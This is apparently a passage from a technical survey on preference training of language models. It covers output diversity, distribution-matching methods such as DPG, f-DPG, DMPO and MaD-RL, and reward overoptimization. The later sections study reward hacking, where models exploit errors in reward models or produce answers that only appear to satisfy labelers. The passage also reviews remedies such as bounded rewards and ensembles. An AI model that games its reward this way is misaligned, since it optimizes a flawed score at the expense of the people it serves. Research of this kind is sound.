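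Other evidence suggests that preference training causes more of the loss of diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Differences in the data may explain the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity toward that of its target, and that some models start out more varied than the target.

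Low diversity isn't always a failure either. Liu found that for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, an aligned model's answers all had the same meaning. But most of those questions have a correct answer, so a model should often repeat it. "Name a shade of blue" is a clearer test. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sampled 100 answers from Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, and found 18 different shades.

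The paper then trained the model to give distinct answers when addressed as "role 1", "role 2" and so on, and rewarded an answer for being different only if it was also good enough. The number of shades rose to 40, and average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose by 10.3 percentage points. So improving quality doesn't have to reduce variety. Weakening the KL penalty alone is less reliable. According to *SAGE* (2026), it can widen the range of solutions but often lowers accuracy on a single attempt or leads to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward.

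### When concentrating on one answer is useful

For many prompts, users want the best answer every time. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives the example of a question about Albert Einstein's birthday. Its model returns to ordinary behavior when the prompt doesn't mention a role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity produces random, unhelpful responses. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or taste.

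Even for questions of taste, matching can satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. Suppose again that 60% of users prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, and the model doesn't know which kind of user is asking. Always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60% of users, while giving the answers in proportion to their popularity satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Under the first policy, however, the minority never get the answer they prefer. Asking users what they like would do better than either policy, which suggests that a matched distribution is most useful when a model is describing a population or when users will see several answers.

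A policy that is good for each user can also have drawbacks for everyone collectively. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another.

Variety can be useful even when a problem has only one correct answer, because a model may get several attempts at it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning with checkable answers often improves accuracy on one attempt but lowers the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. For example, one model might always solve half of a set of problems and never solve the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. The first does better with one attempt, but after ten independent attempts at each problem it has still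 solved only half, while the second has solved over 99% on average.

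## Writing down a target distribution first, then matching it

In RLHF, engineers choose a reward and a penalty, which together determine the target distribution. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start with the target instead. They first define a target distribution by stating what the model's outputs should look like as a whole, then train a language model to approximate it. They call this generation with distributional control. Their target isn't based on human comparisons, but the second step works for any target whose relative probabilities one can compute, including the RLHF target.

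### The nearest distribution that meets the constraints

A requirement can apply to every response, such as "all texts must be about sports", or only to the whole collection, such as "half of the texts must mention a female character". Khalifa and colleagues write both kinds as averages. A feature φ(y) assigns each response a number, for example 1 if the text is about sports and 0 if it isn't, and a constraint fixes the average of φ over the model's responses. An average of 1 means every response has the feature, and 0.5 means half do.

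Many distributions usually satisfy the constraints. To keep as much of the reference model's fluency as possible, Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution p with the smallest KL(p ‖ π0). They use a known theorem that there is exactly one such distribution, provided the constraints don't contradict each other, and that distributions of the following form can approximate it as closely as one likes:

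p(y) = π0(y) · e^(λ·φ(y)) / Z.

Here λ·φ(y) is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The table shows the nearest distribution for several constraints on the four-response example.

| Constraint | A | B | C | D | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0 |
| C and D equally common | 0.514 | 0.308 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.027 |
| C or D half the time | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.223 |
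| Both of these | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.295 |
| Always C or D | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.609 |

To make C and D equally common, we set φ to 1 for D, −1 for C and 0 for the others, and require its average to be 0. The solution is λ = (ln 3)/2, which raises D's score by (ln 3)/2 and lowers C's by the same amount, so D gains ln 3 relative to C. Adding the whole ln 3 to D's score and leaving C's alone would also make them equally common, but the divergence from the reference model would be 0.055 instead of 0.027.

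To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the reference model and weight each response by e^(λ·φ(y)). The weighted average of φ estimates its average under p, so they adjust λ until the estimate matches the required value. This only works if some of the samples have the feature. If 20 samples are drawn in the example, there is a 36% chance that D never appears, and then no λ can make D as common as C. A requirement that every response must meet is easier to impose, because one can delete the responses that fail and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as in the last row of the table.

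### Whether a reward can express the same goal

Korbak and colleagues write that reward maximization cannot define constraints on a whole distribution, because a reward scores one response at a time. This is true when there is no KL penalty. Expected reward is an average of individual rewards, so if an even mixture of responses C and D is optimal, always producing C must be optimal too.

With a KL penalty, however, a reward can produce the result. The distribution p above is the RLHF target when β = 1 and the reward is λ·φ(y). For example, rewards of 0 for A and B, 0.981 for C and 2.079 for D give the fourth row of the table.

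However, this reward no longer measures quality. D gets ln 3 more than C only because the reference model produces it a third as often. If a different reference model gave C and D probabilities of 0.10 each, the same rewards would make D three times as common as C. Halving β with the original reference model would also make D three times as common. So a reward can express the goal, but only after someone has solved for λ with a particular reference model and penalty. MARA, the reward adjustment from the previous section, gets the same ln 3 directly from the reference probabilities.

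### The distributional policy gradient

The formula for p gives the relative probability of any finished response, but it doesn't provide a way to generate a response token by token. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a language model π to minimize the forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ π). If they had samples from p, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They have none, so they use the distributional policy gradient (DPG), which Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each step of the basic version is as follows, where P(y) is the target before division by Z.

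1. Sample responses from the current model π.
2. Give each response the weight P(y)/π(y).
3. Adjust the parameters to raise ln π(y) in proportion to this weight.

The weight corrects for sampling from a distribution other than the target. For the RLHF target with β = 1, the values of P for A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. At the start, their weights equal e^r, which is 1, 2, 4 and 4. As the model approaches the target, all four weights approach Z = 1.9.

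A standard policy gradient has the same form, with a reward in place of the weight, so it is tempting to describe DPG as maximizing the average of P(y)/π(y). But that average is

Σ π(y) · P(y)/π(y) = Σ P(y) = Z,

which is 1.9 for every model that gives all four responses some probability. There is nothing to maximize. Korbak and colleagues explain the discrepancy by pointing out that the weight itself changes as the parameters change. The full gradient of the average has a second term for this change, which DPG omits. For this weight, the two terms cancel exactly. The penalized reward in RLHF also depends on the model, but there the second term averages to zero, so RLHF does maximize an expected reward.

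Khalifa and colleagues sample from an older copy of the model, q, and weight each response by P(y)/q(y). The current model replaces q whenever it is closer to the target than q is. Later samples are then more informative because they include more of the responses that the target favors.

#### A baseline from reinforcement learning

DPG's updates are noisy even after the model matches the target. At that point, every response in the example has weight 1.9, so training still raises the probability of whichever responses it samples. These updates cancel only on average. Policy gradients have the same problem, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, typically the average reward.

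Korbak and colleagues apply this remedy to DPG. They subtract Z, the average weight, from each weight, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the example, the starting weights become −0.9, 0.1, 2.1 and 2.1, and they are all zero once the model matches the target. An ordinary reward baseline has to be re-estimated as the model changes, but Z stays fixed, so engineers can average estimates from all of training.

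They tested the change on ten tasks using GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. In six tasks, every text had to satisfy a requirement, such as containing a certain word. The other four constrained the whole distribution. The table gives the results for the word "amazing".

| Method | Texts with the word | KL(target ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 100% | 134.31 | 78.39 |
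| Reward with KL penalty | 82% | 4.56 | 5.88 |
| DPG | 65% | 2.57 | 5.06 |
| DPG with baseline | 69% | 2.10 | 4.74 |

The model trained only on reward produced text that repeated "amazing" over and over. Adding a baseline to DPG made training more efficient, especially with small batches. With 256 samples per batch, DPG with a baseline needed about a million samples before half of its texts contained "amazing", while DPG without one never reached that level. With 2,048 samples per batch, DPG with a baseline needed four million.

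The baseline improved constraint satisfaction in seven of the ten tasks and reduced divergence from GPT-2 in all ten. The paper also claims lower divergence from the target in all ten, but its results show this in only nine. In the tenth, a task about sports biographies, divergence from the target rose from 0.24 to 0.87.

The comparison with penalized reward is less clear. When texts had to contain a word from a science list, all of the penalized model's texts did, compared with 54% for DPG with a baseline. About 6% of GPT-2's texts already met the requirement, so the ideal distribution's divergence from GPT-2 is only about 2.8. The penalized model's divergence was 5.88, about twice as high as necessary. But the penalized runs automatically adjusted their penalty to target a divergence of 6, and all six ended between 5.88 and 6.03. A lower target might have given a better balance between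 compliance and divergence.

The results for constraints on the whole distribution are also mixed. GPT-2, fine-tuned on biographies, had to mention women in half of its texts. A score for satisfying the constraint, scaled from 0 to 1, rose from 0.19 to 0.80 with DPG and to 0.81 with DPG plus the baseline. But the divergence from the target was 0.39 before training, 0.74 after DPG and 0.33 after DPG with the baseline. Both methods corrected much of the gender imbalance, but DPG alone moved the model further from its target, and DPG with the baseline moved it only slightly closer.

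The divergence estimates may be too inaccurate to support fine distinctions. For the word "WikiLeaks", the penalized model's reported KL(target ‖ model) is 0.00, but 32% of its texts lacked the word, so the true value must be at least −ln 0.68 = 0.39.

### Matching the same target with other divergences

DPG minimizes forward KL and RLHF minimizes reverse KL, but their targets also differ, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the KL direction. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) separate the choice of target from the choice of divergence in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. Their method, f-DPG, can use any f-divergence to match any target whose relative probabilities can be computed.

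An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions with a convex function f for which f(1) = 0. When both distributions give every response some probability, it is

D_f(π ‖ p) = Σ p(y) · f(π(y)/p(y)).

Setting f(t) = −ln t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t · ln t gives reverse KL. Go and colleagues prove that the gradient of any f-divergence is the average of f′(π(y)/p(y)) · ∇ln π(y) over the model's own samples. One can therefore minimize the divergence with an existing policy-gradient program by using −f′(π(y)/p(y)) as the reward.

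The table compares these substitute rewards using u = p(y)/π(y), the response's target probability divided by its current probability. Each formula includes a constant shift that makes it zero at u = 1. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, and Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two.

| Divergence | Reward | u = 0.01 | u = 0.5 | u = 2 | u = 100 |
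|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u − 1 | −0.99 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | ln u | −4.61 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ln [(1 + u)/2] | −0.68 | −0.29 | 0.41 | 3.92 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if u > 1, −0.5 if u < 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Forward KL gives huge rewards to responses that the model produces far too rarely. Reverse KL gives large penalties to responses that the model produces far too often. If the target excludes a response, the penalty is infinite, so reverse KL can't match such a target. Jensen–Shannon avoids both extremes.

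Reverse KL has a practical advantage, though, because it lets RLHF ignore Z. Dividing P by Z only subtracts a constant from ln u, and a constant doesn't affect the average gradient. With Jensen–Shannon or total variation, Z helps determine whether a response is too common or too rare. Go and colleagues estimate Z by averaging P(y)/π(y) over all the samples so far, and in a test with a known Z, the estimates converged to the correct value. Z is harder to estimate for human preference data, which contain thousands of prompts, each with its own Z.

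#### Which divergence worked best

The experiment most relevant to RLHF used the RLHF target with β = 0.1. The reward was the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's probability that a text was positive. One would get the same reward by fitting it to the choices of an annotator who follows the Luce rule, choosing texts in proportion to that probability. Matching this target with reverse KL is ordinary RLHF, so the other three methods are other ways to reach the same target.

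Reverse KL produced the most positive text and the lowest reverse KL divergence, but it did not reduce the other three divergences. The other methods reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. The model trained with reverse KL also produced texts that overlapped more with one another, scoring 0.70 on a 0-to-1 measure, compared with 0.62 for forward KL and 0.64 for Jensen–Shannon. Its individual texts were more fluent, however, with a perplexity of 53 compared with about 59 for the others.

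The pattern was different when texts had to contain one of four words. On average, 45% of texts contained the word after training with forward KL, 60% with reverse KL or total variation, and 66% with Jensen–Shannon. The methods did not differ significantly in diversity. Forward KL did worst even when measured by forward KL.

In a task that required science biographies with an even gender balance, reverse KL gave the best results, though apparently with some loss of diversity. Another task aimed to make GPT-2 write as favorably about Muslims as about Christians, and the ratio of the two favorability scores rose from 0.68 to an average of 0.80. Total variation did poorly in this second task because the model started near the target, where the total variation reward jumps between −0.5 and 0.5 in response to tiny differences.

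On the sentiment, word and gender tasks, reverse KL tended to give high alignment with low diversity, and forward KL the opposite. No other method beat Jensen–Shannon on both measures in any of these tasks. The differences persisted when Go and colleagues increased the model from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These results support Jensen–Shannon as a reasonable default, although 1.5 billion parameters is small by current standards and none of the targets used real human comparisons.

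#### Approximation error and noise

As the background section explained, the choice of divergence should matter only if the model can't represent the target. That section compared a uniform and a peaked model of the target (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45), and the table adds two divergences to the comparison.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
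| Peaked | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Jensen–Shannon prefers the uniform model by a small margin, and total variation rates the two models equally.

Go and colleagues took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on movie reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2. The two models have the same architecture, so there was no approximation error. Reverse KL sharply reduced the model's diversity at first, but the model later recovered and reached the target. Forward KL made slow progress and moved the model further from the target in total variation. So limited capacity can't be the only reason for the differences between methods, and noise also matters.

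Forward KL updates are noisy when the target requires something rare. GPT-2, for example, uses "amazing" in about one text in a thousand. If the target allows only those texts, each gets a forward KL weight of 1,000 and every other text gets 0. A batch of 250 samples from GPT-2 has a 78% chance of not containing the word at all, and otherwise one or two samples determine the whole update. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did comparatively poorly. The objective favors covering the whole target, but training with finite samples may not achieve that.

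Li, Zhou and colleagues replace the reverse KL penalty with divergences such as forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, so that training keeps returning to the reference model's responses. This changes the target distribution, unlike f-DPG. It may preserve more of the reference model's variety, but GX-Chen and colleagues showed that even a forward KL penalty leaves equally rewarded responses in the same ratio as under the reference model.

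#### When the target is another language model

The GPT-2 experiment is closely related to on-policy distillation, in which a model, the student, learns from a stronger one, the teacher. The student writes responses, the teacher calculates how probable it finds them, and training minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher. The reward for a response is

ln p_teacher(y) − ln π(y).

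If the teacher is exactly the RLHF target, this equals the penalized RLHF reward divided by β, minus the constant ln Z. On-policy distillation from an ideal RLHF model therefore has the same objective as RLHF, up to scale and a constant. In the example with β = 1, an untrained student's rewards equal the implicit rewards from the section on DPO.

The training signal is more detailed, because the teacher gives a probability for every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for the whole response. The teacher's probabilities already sum to one, so there is no Z to estimate, and engineers can sample from the teacher if they prefer forward KL. But distillation still depends on human comparisons, because someone must have used them to train the teacher, and any preferences the teacher has lost are missing from the target.

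### Reward-shaped targets for reasoning

Most recent work on distribution matching uses problems whose answers a program can check. It tests how well training matches a target distribution, but gives little evidence about whether a reward fitted to human choices produces a good target.

FlowRL (2025) sets a target distribution proportional to an exponential of the reward and trains an additional component to estimate the normalizing constant Z. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, FlowRL still minimizes reverse KL and so can still concentrate on a few solutions. That paper proposes distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), which adds a matching term to GRPO.

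For each prompt, DMPO samples a group of responses and calculates two sets of shares. The target shares are proportional to e^(r(y)/α), where α is a temperature. The model's shares are proportional to the exponential of each response's average log-probability per token. The matching term is the squared difference between the two sets. If the group were A, B, C and D, with α = 1, the target shares would equal the annotator's distribution p*, (0.091, 0.182, 0.364, 0.364).

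The paper states that with a strong enough matching term, the model would sample responses in proportion to e^(r/α). This holds for single-token responses but not for longer ones, because the matching term uses the average log-probability per token. Suppose two responses have 400 tokens each and rewards that differ by 0.1. With α = 1, matching the shares requires their average log-probabilities per token to differ by 0.1, so their total log-probabilities differ by 40. The better response would then be about 10¹⁷ times as probable as the other, instead of 1.1 times. Two equally good responses of the same length would still be equally probable, but if their lengths differed, the longer one would usually be much rarer.

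DMPO's main test used optimization problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Solution quality measures how close valid answers come to a good reference solution, and invalid answers count as zero. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Valid answers, image problems | Solution quality, image problems | Average accuracy, mathematics |
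|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7 | 38.4 | 42.5 |
| FlowRL | 58.6 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| DMPO | 61.9 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

The FlowRL figures come from a competing method's paper, so they aren't strong evidence against FlowRL. DMPO did better than GRPO on both kinds of task, but these results don't show that forward KL is the reason, because squared error stays the same when the two distributions are swapped and so has no direction. The matching term alone achieved a solution quality of 38.5%, about the same as GRPO, so the gain came from combining the matching term with GRPO. DMPO's outputs also had lower entropy than GRPO's. The paper interprets this as "structured diversity", but better solutions are only indirect evidence of more varied ones.

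DMPO's group comparison is convenient for human preferences because it needs no global Z, and a reward model can score a group as easily as a program can. However, dividing by length would change how often the model expresses each preference. A reward gap that represents a 60/40 split between annotators would become a near certainty in long responses.

### Choosing the mix of answers directly

The methods described so far assign probabilities to individual wordings. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) instead set target frequencies for categories of responses, such as solutions written in a particular language. For each prompt, they sample a group of responses, sort them into categories and compare the observed frequencies with the target. They give a higher reward to responses in categories that appear less often than the target.

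Suppose a group contains 12 responses in category C and 4 in category D, and the target is an even split. The forward KL reward is the target frequency divided by the observed frequency, minus 1, which gives −0.33 for C and 1 for D. This is the DPG weight applied to categories, with a baseline of 1. Reverse KL gives −0.41 and 0.69, and a simpler reward based on squared error gives −0.25 and 0.25. All three rewards become zero when the observed frequencies match the target, so there is no need to solve for λ in advance.

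A category missing from the group can't receive a reward. If D made up 5% of responses, it would be missing from 44% of groups of 16. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore first used supervised fine-tuning to make every category reasonably common.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. One target split the responses equally among all five languages, and the other split them equally among three and excluded the remaining two. The reward combined correctness, weighted between 0.55 and 0.90, with how closely the responses matched the target.

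When trained on correctness alone, the model started with a nearly even mix of languages but came to use mostly Chinese for one set of mathematics problems and mostly Spanish for another. The reward didn't directly favor any language, so this is the same kind of collapse as in the earlier task with the numbers 1 and 2. When the target excluded two languages, the KL and Jensen–Shannon rewards brought the model closer to the requested mix than squared error did. Matching the target also traded off against accuracy, as expected if the model solves problems better in some languages than in others.

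This approach could address the problem in the 60/40 example from the previous section, where the RLHF target depends heavily on the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the majority's answer 20% of the time. With the forward KL reward and a KL penalty of strength 0.04, the value used in these experiments, the ideal optimum gives that answer 58% of the time. RLHF gives it 27% of the time at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.1. Counting categories also works for opinions that can be worded in many ways, because every wording counts toward the same share.

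However, someone has to define the categories, build a reliable classifier and decide on the shares. Comparisons give the shares directly only in simple cases, such as two opinions with one vote per person. As the coffee example showed, pooled comparisons among three options can make a compromise look like the most popular choice. A survey asking people for their favorite answer would be a better source for the target shares than the comparisons used to train a reward model.

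## When the reward model is wrong

The targets in earlier sections differ only moderately when the rewards are accurate, but much more when the reward has a large error. Suppose we add a fifth response, E, to the four-response example. E is bad, but the reward model mistakenly scores it at 20. The reference model produces E once in a million samples.

With β = 1, E's weight in the RLHF target is 0.000001 × e^20 = 485, while the other four responses have a combined weight of 1.9. E therefore gets 99.6% of the probability. One round of training on winners gives E a probability of at most two in a million, even if annotators share the mistake and choose E whenever it appears.

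The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty for any one response is limited. A model that always produces E has a divergence of ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 from the reference model. Its objective is the reward of 20 minus a penalty of 13.8, or 6.2, while no model that avoids E can score above 0.642. With β = 2, the penalty would be 27.6, more than the reward, and E's share of the target distribution would fall to 1.6%.

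Exponentiated reward can grow without limit even as the win rate approaches 100%. Raising E's reward from 5 to 20 multiplies e^r by 3.3 million but raises E's win rate against A only from 99.3% to almost 100%. A reward of 20 implies that A would beat E once in 485 million comparisons. No realistic set of comparisons could justify that score, so it comes from extrapolation.

Training may not find E, since there is a 90% chance that E never appears in 100,000 samples from the reference model. But training can reach many other errors gradually. If a reward model overrates length, for example, slightly longer answers score slightly higher, so training can lengthen answers little by little until they are much longer.

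### Measuring overoptimization

Reward overoptimization occurs when a model's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its responses levels off or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a "gold" reward model in their place.

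The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held out a tenth of these pairs and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

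Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gain in gold score fitted these curves:

- **Best-of-n:** d · (a − b · d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and b controls how soon the gains turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

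Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms, so the curves describe the data without explaining it. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons generally helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower the gold score, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimization.

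#### What the KL penalty changed

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one made the gold score stop changing earlier in training, but the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty raised the proxy score at the same divergence, so it widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping and warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

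This fits the idealized calculation in which ten unpenalized updates exactly reached an RLHF target. A penalty can stop the model before it optimizes the reward too far, but in these runs it didn't produce better responses along the way. That weakens the 2022 argument that the divergence term explains RLHF's success, at least when the reward is wrong.

Random noise in the reward can't explain the decline either. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then the gold score rises, on average, half as much as the proxy score, but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer track quality.

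### Evidence since 2022

The 2022 experiment used GPT-3 models and did not find a clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

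σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A KL budget of 8 allows a gain of up to 4σ, but only if pM is at least about 1,500. A budget of 16 allows 5.7σ, but pM must then be about 4.4 million. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The bound holds because, in this model, choosing a response nobody has compared brings no expected gain. A reward model that reflected the uncertainty about such responses would give E an average score instead of 20.

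To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Log M itself explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy are stronger evidence of slow growth than of the square root specifically. They reweighted and selected responses from fixed pools of 8,192 per prompt rather than training a language model. A response as rare as E would have less than a 1% chance of being in such a pool.

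#### DPO without a reward model to exploit

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak regularization, the models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores.

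IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO, which gives IPO's bounded target some of the experimental support that the original IPO paper lacked. Larger models were also less prone to it. Models whose implicit rewards ranked the pairs more accurately did not reliably write better summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the gaps in coverage described in the section on DPO. If no comparison includes E, the DPO loss does not limit E's probability. In a small simulation with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

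*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also finds that DPO-style methods get worse as they drift from the reference model. Its method multiplies the loss by a capped weight that accounts for the reference model's distribution, and the paper reports that this helps most when regularization is weak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that overoptimization persists across RLHF, DPO and methods that select responses while the model is in use.

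### Catastrophic Goodhart

Response E needed a large KL divergence to dominate the target distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, under some conditions, a policy can earn a very high reward with only a tiny divergence. They write the proxy reward as true value plus error and examine how often the reference model's responses receive extreme scores. Scores are heavy-tailed if, for every positive c, the probability of a score above t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ct) as t grows.

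If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, then for any average proxy reward and any positive KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves that reward at that divergence. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of rewards above a large threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant.

For example, suppose the reference model's outputs score above a large t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above 10,000 to 0.001 adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.02. With a higher threshold, the same gain in reward requires even less KL divergence. If the probability of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, raising the probability of scores above 10,000 to 0.001 would require a KL divergence of about 10.

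A heavy tail makes the normalizing constant Z of the RLHF target infinite for every β. The target distribution then doesn't exist, and the penalized objective has no maximum.

Such a policy gains almost nothing in true value if true value is light-tailed, because a light-tailed quantity can't change much when the KL divergence is close to zero. This holds even if the error depends on true value. But the theorem only proves that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training would more likely increase both reward and divergence, though they expect little true value if engineers cap the divergence.

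Selecting responses by a threshold has a similar weakness. If the reward model's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, keeping only responses above a very high proxy score gives the same average true value as not selecting. Supervised training on responses selected by a reward model is therefore not necessarily safer.

#### Real reward models and dependent errors

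Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat looked roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. Its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but the highest-scoring one was only about 1.9 above the chat model's average and was extremely improbable under that model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

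Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is light-tailed but unbounded, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β shrinks. That conflicts with the decline Gao and colleagues measured.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and value explains the conflict. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses. For middling responses, its errors average zero but are large. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses, so selecting only the very highest scores does not improve quality, even though neither quality nor error has a heavy tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025)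 extends the theory to cases where error and true value are dependent.

### Errors that preferred data inherits

The ceiling on win rates limits the effect of errors about rare responses, but it does little about errors on common ones. Suppose annotators mistakenly judge A, the most common response, to be as good as C and D. A's probability should fall, but it rises from 0.50 to 0.55 after one round of training on winners, or to 0.59 under the RLHF target for β = 1.

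When labelers choose answers that only appear to meet the request, the error is hard to detect because the reward model's scores match the labels. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people actually want.

The ceiling also limits how much a single round of training on winners can raise the probability of rare responses that deserve a high reward.

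Repeating the process removes much of this protection. If the judges in every round make the same mistake about E, the probability of E roughly doubles each round, reaching 0.1% after ten rounds and 65% after twenty. Best-of-n has the same problem at large n because it returns E whenever E is among the samples, which happens with a probability of about 16 in a million for n = 16 and 63% for n = 1,000,000. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also finds that best-of-n is open to reward hacking, even though it is optimal for win rate when n is well tuned.

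### How remedies change the target

The table shows the expected number of times E appears per million samples under several possible remedies, with all other responses scored correctly. For the ensembles, one of five reward models gives E a score of 20 and the other four give it 0.

| Target | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 996,100 | over 999,999 |
| Reward capped at 5 | 78 | over 999,999 |
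| Win rate as the reward | 1.6 | 69 |
| Average of five reward models | 29 | over 999,999 |
| Lowest of five reward models | 0.5 | under 0.001 |
| Chi-squared penalty in place of KL | 21 | 191 |

#### Bounded rewards

A cap of 5 limits E's weight to e^(5/β) times its reference probability. This limit is strict at β = 1 but useless at β = 0.1, so the right cap depends on the penalty coefficient β. Using the win rate against the reference model works better here because it also compresses the differences among good responses.

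*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reward in a method called preference as reward (PAR). PAR scores a response by the reward model's predicted probability that it beats a reference response. Averaged over many reference responses, this probability is the win rate, so PAR has the same form of target as IPO but reaches it with reinforcement learning.

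In one experiment, Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO for one pass through a preference dataset and compared with the supervised model it started from. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell to 0.1% with ordinary rewards but was 70.8% with PAR. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0%, probably because the ceiling can rise along with the scores. Lower fixed ceilings improved ordinary training, as did increasing the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

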